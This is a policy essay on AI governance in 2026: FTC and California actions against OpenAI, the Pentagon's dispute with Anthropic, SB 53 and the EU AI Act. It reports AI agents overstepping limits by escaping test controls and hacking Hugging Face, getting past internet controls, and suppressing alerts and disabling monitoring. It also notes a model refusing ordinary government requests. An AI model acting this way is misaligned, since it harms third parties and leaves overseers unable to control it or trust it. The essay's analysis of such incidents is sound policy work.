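The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and has done so against firms that took poor care of people's data. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) revealed the agency's inquiry into AI developers on 30 September. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath.

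This shows that officials, unlike METR's researchers, can compel a company to hand over documents, and that they don't need a new AI law to do so. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable for harm when a hacking test they ordered ends in a real hack.

The inquiry also came about two months after the attack, and it may not fit the offence very well. The FTC protects consumers, but the agents broke into a business. The agency may find it easier to show that a company exaggerated its products' safety than that it ran a test carelessly. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can only seek an order, and the company would be fined if it broke that order. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer law the day before the subpoenas, but their suit concerned ChatGPT's effects on young people and mental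 health.

### Promises kept and broken

The leading developers had already made eight voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, including to test their models, share information about risks and protect their model files from theft. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored sixteen signatories on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model files was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

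The scores count only what companies disclosed, so a firm that guarded its models well but said nothing about it would score as badly as one that did nothing. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their security measures. But the public can't rely much on a promise that outsiders can't check, whether or not the company keeps it. The study also shows that some companies did most of what they had pledged.

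OpenAI had the highest score, but its agents attacked Hugging Face a year later. This is a reason for caution about what such scores can predict.

Anthropic had made the most demanding promise, to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate to the danger of its models. It dropped the promise in February 2026, five months before the attack. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge mattered most in that situation, when rivals are close behind and everyone is tempted to hurry. Anthropic did change the policy openly instead of keeping a pledge it no longer meant to honour, but it could not have dropped a legal requirement on its own.

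The pauses later in 2026 are some evidence that voluntary restraint can work. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training again got past its internet controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks.

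At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. No law required OpenAI to do this, so the decision is evidence against the claim that AI companies will always put a release ahead of safety.

Part of the explanation is that a model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product. A bank doesn't want an agent that might break into another bank, and a developer that had just had a public disaster could expect much harsher treatment after a second one. Shelving the model protected OpenAI as well as strangers, so it is good evidence of how the company handles dangers that could also hurt it, but weaker evidence for other dangers. Nearly all of these pauses also came after an accident that did limited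 harm, and learning from accidents works well as long as the first one is small.

### Why it costs more to stop alone

A company that pauses by itself bears the whole cost of the delay and shares the benefit with everyone, including its rivals. Suppose there are two developers, and that each one's pause makes an industry-wide disaster less likely by enough to be worth $3 billion to each of them. Pausing costs a company $1 billion in delay. If only one of them pauses, another $4 billion of business moves to its rival. With these invented numbers, the company's gain or loss is:

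| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | +$5 billion | −$2 billion |
| Company continues | +$7 billion | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $2 billion better off if it continues. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get nothing, although each could have had $5 billion if both had paused. The table doesn't include the public's gain from a pause, which might be much larger.

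The result depends on the $4 billion of lost business. If pausing would lose a company less than $2 billion of business, it would do better to pause even if no other company did. Anthropic's new condition about a significant lead makes sense for this reason, because a company far ahead loses few customers while it waits. The pauses of August and September also fit, since another escape might have harmed OpenAI more than a few weeks' delay did. Companies are most likely to show restraint when they are far ahead or afraid of what might happen if they continue, and least likely when several are about equally advanced.

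### Agreeing to slow down together

Dario Amodei tried to address this problem in an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and in the table above, one such company is enough to undo an agreement.

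Antitrust law makes coordination difficult because it forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. The ban protects customers from the higher prices that follow when, for example, steel companies agree to make less steel. Developers who agreed to delay their next models would be making a similar agreement, however good their motives, and their lawyers would probably advise against it. This is why some people propose an antitrust exemption for companies that agree to slow down.

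An exemption would remove a legal obstacle, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down, and a company could still sign an agreement and cheat. It could also protect harmful agreements. Three developers who may lawfully discuss how fast to release models would find it easier to fix prices too, or to agree on a "safe" pace that suits the leading company. A government could limit this by approving each agreement and monitoring how the companies used it. But it would then be supervising the industry, so people who preferred self-regulation because they distrust officials would still have to rely on them.

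Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, objects to the whole approach. She says Amodei wants AI companies to police themselves while the government's part is to grant the exemption and persuade China to do something similar. She compares this with Meta, which began governing itself more visibly around 2018, mainly, she thinks, to keep the government away. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children.

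She also argues that existing laws apply to AI companies. Product liability law covers defective goods, tort law covers negligence and recklessness, and consumer protection law covers companies that injure people by failing to take adequate precautions. Several judges have already let such cases against AI companies go ahead. Executives can be personally liable, and she wants state and federal enforcers to hold them accountable immediately for the attack on Hugging Face and similar breaches.

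Much of this is right, and people who argue for new powers as though no law applied should take it seriously. Khan is more confident about criminal liability than the lawyers are, but the hacking statute requires intent, which is a real obstacle. She also doesn't think existing law is enough. She wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the AI giants, so that no single company controls a critical technology along with its inputs and distribution. Separating a developer from its chip or cloud business needn't make the race worse, but splitting one developer into two competitors probably would, by the reasoning in the table.

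But she also writes that the courts go easy on corporate lawbreaking and that the Trump administration has stopped enforcing the law against wealthy interests. If so, the laws she lists protect people much less than they appear to, and the same judges and officials would apply and enforce any law Congress added. Someone who shares her view has reason to prefer measures that work even when officials do little to enforce them, such as a right for victims to sue or a duty to publish.

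### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them getting into other people's systems. Each company also agreed to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the audits and see that the company fixes any problems.

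These are sensible answers to what went wrong at OpenAI. A team whose job was to follow up each alarm might well have stopped the run in June. But each company sets its own standards and hires its own auditor, who will have the same reasons as Boeing's authorised representatives to avoid a quarrel. If the audit finds problems, the accord relies on the company's own board to respond. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it.

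The first public sign of progress came on 3 December, when officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Taking two months from the signing to produce a timetable is not unreasonably slow for a new audit system, but OpenAI's agents took only three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face.

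In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Ferguson is a vice-chairman of the group, and its tasks include considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. He has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and he says he will strictly enforce existing laws. His agency, the FTC, could make the accord partly enforceable. If a developer tells customers that it follows the accord and an auditor's report shows otherwise, the FTC could sue it for deception, but only if someone outside the company sees the report.

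## The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. The US Defense Department declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic lost an appeal against the department four days before the head of Anthropic signed the White House accord. The dispute is good evidence on the fourth of the five questions, whether people can trust the body that holds the power, because the officials' emails, memos and threats are in a court record.

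### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The defence department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. But Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

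In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to stay within the law wouldn't protect people much.

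The department answered that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander could reasonably object to having to make that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though the company did nothing to stop it and Amodei told the department he had no objection.

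On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

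Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to stop. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", announced the designation, and declared that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

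### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

The first law, section 3252, dates from 2010. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Congress was worried about hostile outsiders slipping malicious code into military equipment. The second, section 4713, dates from 2018 and gives a similar power in different words.

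The government's written case under section 3252 was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown as the company engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". But Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and the department tests every new version before using it. The government eventually dropped the claim about remote access and argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model. Michael doesn't seem to have been very alarmed. On 4 March, two days after he wrote the memo, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

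Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond, and misused section 3252. She rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the department free to stop buying Claude.

The lawsuit led the government to narrow its demands before Lin's first order. Justice Department lawyers told her that defence contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic.

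Anthropic did much worse in Washington, where the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict.

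On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse military ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

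The majority's fear has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But a buyer can discover open refusals by testing the model and then buy a different one, whereas sabotage is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it. If a law against sabotage also covers open refusals, officials who object to how a product works can use the law to find that its maker threatens the country.

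The two courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but the wording of the statutes explains much of the difference in outcome. Lin read section 3252 as requiring a covert act by an adversary. The Washington majority, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, read "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control", all of which a company can do without bad intent.

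The Washington ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't bar other federal agencies from buying Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

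### What critics of regulation can conclude

Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies but left few clear limits on the government's power to punish them. Londono thinks this endangers constitutionally protected speech, and that limits on government are as urgent as limits on companies. Cato had already joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which backed Anthropic in the California case.

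A critic of AI regulation can also point out that Congress gave officials a power to deal with hidden threats, and they used it on a company that had openly disagreed with them. An AI safety agency would also have to act on dangers that are hard to prove, and judges would be tempted to defer to its experts. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". That description fits every frontier model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. If opacity were enough to justify a ban, officials could ban whichever developer they disliked.

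The government's measures could also do a lot of damage before a court stopped them. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about them, and Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin had suspended most of the measures. Other companies can also learn from the example without being targeted. Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

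Retaliation of this kind could make AI less safe by discouraging developers from speaking openly about risks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, urged the court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. If a developer's warnings can help the government blacklist it, other developers have a reason to say less. This would weaken transparency rules most, because they depend on companies describing the dangers of their products.

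The dispute shows how one administration treated one company, and the department was acting as an angry customer as well as a protector of the public. A safety agency that bought nothing from AI developers would have fewer reasons to quarrel with them. But legislators cannot choose which president will use a law, so it makes sense to judge a proposed power partly by what officials like these would do with it.

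### Powers that officials already had

Supporters of AI regulation can reply that none of this required an AI safety law. The officials used procurement laws from 2010 and 2018 and threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had no legal basis. Even if Congress never passes an AI safety law, a future defense secretary could do everything Hegseth did.

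Leicht's *Locked Down* describes officials controlling AI companies with even less legal basis. According to Leicht, they stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its Mythos model and told OpenAI to delay its 5.6 models. Both companies complied, although Leicht says no statute gave officials that authority. Leicht also writes that after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the administration took it off the market by imposing export controls. This is one commentator's account and deserves less weight than the court record. If it is right, officials can already withdraw a model from sale without a licensing law.

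Informal pressure is hard to challenge in court. Anthropic could sue over the designation because Hegseth had signed an order, but a company that gives in to a phone call has no order to contest. Leicht therefore wants Congress to pass limited legislation soon, before officials get used to deciding these matters alone. He worries that a law written in a panic after a disaster would give officials more power, as the Patriot Act did after the September 11 attacks.

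The reply is weaker as a defence of strong new powers. Procurement law covers only what the government buys, and Anthropic kept selling Claude to everyone else. If the law required a licence for each new model, a hostile official could cut the company off from all its customers, and would have more lawful ways to do it than Hegseth had. Existing abuses are a good reason to write limits into the law and to avoid giving officials wide discretion over releases.

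### Who decides how the military uses AI

The department's supporters say it was defending democratic control of the armed forces. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Unlike a president, Amodei can't be voted out. If every supplier kept a list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to plan around the moral judgments of a dozen companies. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

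The argument gives the government a good reason to stop buying Claude. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military switch. But the argument doesn't show that the government may damage a company's other business because the company turned down its terms. The department also worried that Claude might reach its systems inside another contractor's product. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already cover risky subcontractors, and that the problem didn't appear in Michael's memo.

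Congress is also part of the elected government, and it decided when the defense secretary may exclude a supplier and what he must do first. When Hegseth skipped those steps, he overrode Congress as well as Anthropic. Congress can also change what counts as "lawful". If it thinks the law on AI surveillance is out of date, it can amend it, and the military would then have to follow the new limits whatever its contracts say. That would be better protection than Anthropic's terms of service, which the company can't enforce and can rewrite whenever it likes.

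### What safeguards would have changed

Supporters of regulation can also point out that the courts did restrain the government. In the case under section 3252, which has a narrow definition, a judge suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders within four weeks. But the same department, acting on nearly the same facts, has so far won under section 4713. The judges were also different, and a rehearing could still change the result, but the contrast suggests that judicial review can protect a company only as far as the wording of the statute allows.

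A legislature could add other safeguards, but any that slowed a vindictive official would also slow an official trying to stop a real danger.

A law can define triggers, events that must happen before officials may act. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts this idea from banking regulation. Controls on a developer would tighten when a model crossed a threshold that officials had declared in advance, and officials would have to explain any use of discretion by reference to a published measure of risk. If section 4713 had required a failed security test or evidence of tampering, Hegseth probably couldn't have used it. The department said it was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious changes, but it never claimed in the California case to have found any. However, triggers would also make an official with good grounds for suspicion wait for evidence, and a later government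 could loosen them. Mehta notes that American regulators tightened their rules for designating systemically important financial companies in 2023 and proposed undoing part of the change in 2026.

A law could require officials to get a judge's approval before a designation takes effect, and Anthropic's own draft of a federal AI bill contains a court-order clause. In this dispute, the government would have had to defend Michael's memo before its measures frightened any customers. Judge Lin would very likely have refused permission, although the majority on the Washington court might have granted it for defence work. The law could allow a temporary order of a few days in emergencies, but the department would have struggled to show that this was one, since it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

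**Independent bodies.** The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. An intelligence official would have had less at stake, but would still have worked for Hegseth. Even formal independence might not have helped much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is supposed to be independent of the president, prohibited the use of Claude the day after Trump's post, and the Securities and Exchange Commission soon told its staff to remove it. Leicht would put more of the expertise outside government, in private evaluators and in an investigator like the NTSB. They could have told the public in March that Anthropic had no way to access the military's models, but they couldn't have overruled Hegseth.

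The officials announced the punishment immediately, but Anthropic learned the factual basis for it only after suing. If they had been required to show Michael's memo to the company first, its engineers could have corrected the mistake about remote access before the designation took effect. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth's six identical letters left this out.

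A duty like this needs a penalty for ignoring it. The Washington majority excused the missing notice because it thought a chance to respond "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. By that reasoning, an official who has already decided has less need to follow the procedure than one who is willing to listen. Congress could fix this by making any designation void if officials skip the required steps.

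Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic has no end date. If it had been set to expire after 90 days unless he renewed it with new evidence, he would have had to make his case again at the start of June. By then the National Security Agency, which is part of his department, had reportedly begun using Mythos. He might have renewed the designation anyway, but he would have had to explain why a company that his intelligence staff relied on was too dangerous for the rest of the military.

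## California and the European Union: the reasons lawmakers gave

Congress wrote the laws used against Anthropic to address dangers other than AI. California and the European Union have passed laws specifically on AI and published their reasons, and California's governor also published his reasons for rejecting an earlier bill. All of them accepted that AI was risky. They were less consistent in justifying their choice of measures, and the EU gave the weakest justification for the rules that bind frontier developers.

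### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, written by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill's two main parts. Developers would have had to submit plans to test for and prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sued them for damages if they failed and a disaster followed.

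Developers would also have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The final text added yearly outside audits and a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers could release a model without the board's approval, so this wasn't a licensing bill, but it forbade releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

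Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and said California might have to act alone. He objected only to how this bill would regulate AI. He thought its test, based on training cost, would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

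In a reply published by the California State Senate, Wiener said that Newsom's veto message had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A badly aimed rule can do both. Wiener's better point was that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions, only promises that nobody could enforce. Newsom compared SB 1047 with a law that would fit the risks more closely, but he had no such bill to sign.

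Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, generalises this complaint. Though sceptical of most AI regulation, he noticed that writers who wanted rules against AI catastrophes kept opposing the actual bills. They objected to vague terms, too few enforcement staff and costs that weigh more on small firms, but almost any law has these faults. Salib thinks a critic should describe a better law and give some reason to expect it to pass. This is Demsetz's warning against the nirvana approach, applied to opponents of regulation. In California, though, waiting did produce another law within a year.

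### What SB 53 asks for instead

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify" and recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as the weaker sequel to SB 1047 and an attempt to write those recommendations into law.

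| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Write a safety plan, hire an auditor and take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
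| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it guards the model's files and how it uses outside evaluators. The company chooses the answers, so it could write that it rarely uses outside evaluators and still comply. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it may remove trade secrets if it explains why.

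A large developer must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries matter because a model can do harm before any customer has used it, as OpenAI's agents did. No developer may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

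A company can also lower its own standard, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a rule, a company could still drop a promise like Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

California's legislature gave modest reasons for SB 53, and they fit the law quite well. It found that leading developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. It wanted to follow the most advanced research without burdening smaller companies. It also admitted that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, which SB 53 doesn't directly require.

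Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, the law he signed, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and ignores how people use a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already shown that this threshold was crude. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding, though it was far smaller and almost certainly below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies according to their total spending on research or computing. SB 53's revenue test is a step towards this, and the law also counts the computing power used in later rounds of training. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out a yearly review of the definitions, but the department can only recommend changes.

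In 2025 Newsom accepted a threshold he had rejected in 2024. The best argument for doing so is that a badly aimed rule does less damage when it mostly requires documents, though he doesn't seem to have made that argument himself. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that his signing statement stressed the lack of a federal framework and California's chance to set an example. Lobbying probably mattered too. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after pressure from the technology industry.

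### The first year of the California law

SB 53's first big test went badly. The state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

California's law defines a "critical safety incident" to include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophe of the size the law specifies. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and caused damage far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. That exception arguably doesn't apply here, since OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception of its own staff.

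SB 1047 would have required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own initiative. The bill might well have covered the attack, and Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill. Wiener has a point about the definition of an incident, but the legislature could have put a broader definition into SB 53 without adopting the rest of SB 1047.

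Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now says California's current law is too weak and should require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws. He opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. The suit makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another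 for public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a community.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These weren't 80 attacks on other companies. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

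The suit's outcome could strengthen or weaken the case for more regulation. If Bonta wins the changes he wants with a subpoena and two general laws, then existing law protected people better than advocates of new rules thought. If he loses because hacking by an agent doesn't fit those laws, the case for a specific duty gets stronger. The money matters less than the court order. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 incidents would cost each defendant only $200,000 if the court counted each incident as one violation. The court might count differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

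SB 53's fines are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under that clause if they fail to report.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are complying, because incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. In October, the Associated Press reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That seems closer to what SB 53 covers than the July attack does, but outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with names removed.

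### Checking what companies write

Critics had predicted some of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argued that the law makes companies disclose their intentions, but that catastrophic risks require verified compliance. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more hopeful, and expects the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports to give officials continuous oversight. These documents might do so if they cover the incidents that officials most need to know about.

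In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may entrench a bad policy, while those who wait for evidence may leave people exposed. A law that generates evidence is supposed to help with both problems. But they also say that California still has to develop its system of outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps, since they mostly concern the verification that the policy depends on.

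California turned to independent evaluators in a 2026 law, SB 813. Much of the argument about such evaluators concerns what developers should get for submitting to them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a system much like the licensed private verifiers that Hadfield and Freedman favour. Developers that volunteered for certification would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection could persuade more companies to accept inspection. But it weakens liability, and if certifiers compete for developers' business, a lenient one may attract the most. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete. The public would depend heavily on these safeguards, because victims might no longer be able to sue.

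Other states have mostly followed California. New York's RAISE Act is close to SB 53, after negotiations cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million in the version Salib defended to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring the outside audits that California left out.

### How the EU chose its approach

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces this method to Britain in the 1990s, when it became popular as a way to reduce over-regulation. The idea is that officials who can't inspect everything should inspect what is most dangerous and leave the rest alone. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. It places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a university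 place. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must enter it in an EU database and show that it meets the Act's requirements. In most cases the company does this assessment itself.

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal in April 2021. Its internal review board had rejected the first draft. The final version compared five policies:

1. a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
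2. separate rules for particular sectors or problems
3. binding rules for high-risk uses in every sector
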